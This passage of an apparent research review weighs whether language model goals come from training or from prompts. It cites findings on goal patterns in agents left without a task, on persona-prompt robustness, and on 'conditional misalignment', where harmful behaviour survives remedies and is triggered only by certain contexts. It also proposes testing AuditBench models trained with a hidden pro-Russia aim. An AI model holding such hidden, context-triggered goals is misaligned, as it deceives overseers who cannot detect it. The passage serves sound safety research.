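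*What Do LLM Agents Do When Left Alone?* (2025) found that agents with a memory and a continuous loop but no assigned task fell into patterns that were consistent across models and runs. If goals came only from the prompt, these agents should have had no particular direction. The result therefore favours the view that training also gives models goals, although the shared scaffold could have encouraged some of the same patterns in every model.

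Trained associations can also influence an agent that is successfully pursuing its prompted goal. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes an agent that must fetch a key, unlock a door and reach a goal square. The agent succeeded every time, but adding a goal-like object that served no purpose systematically affected its behaviour. The researchers suggest that the agent had learned to associate things like keys with progress in games. This result counts somewhat against Goldstein and Kirk-Giannini's expectation that language agents would treat keys only as a means to an end.

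How much a prompt can change a model depends on how the model was trained. In *PerMix-RLVR* (2026), persona prompts had less effect on models trained by reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers than on models trained by imitation. For example, telling the former to be a kindergartener made less difference to their mathematics. This could be because their character is more fixed or because they concentrate on the problem, and the result doesn't clearly support either explanation over the other.

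Weckauff and colleagues describe an intermediate possibility, the persona selection model. On this account, a language model learns to simulate many characters from its original training text, and later training refines one of them and makes it the default. The prompt could then bring out a different one. This would explain why models take up new roles so readily but also fall back on a familiar one. It fits the finding in *Conditional misalignment* (2026) that common remedies for emergent misalignment can leave harmful behaviour in place but restrict it to certain contexts. A model may then seem harmless until its prompt resembles the data that made it harmful.

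Renaming the AuditBench models that learned from documents would help decide between these views. If a model that favours Russia's interests stopped doing so when its prompt gave it a name other than PRISM-4, the name would be selecting one of several characters stored in the weights. If it still favoured them under any name, the trained aim would be part of its default character.
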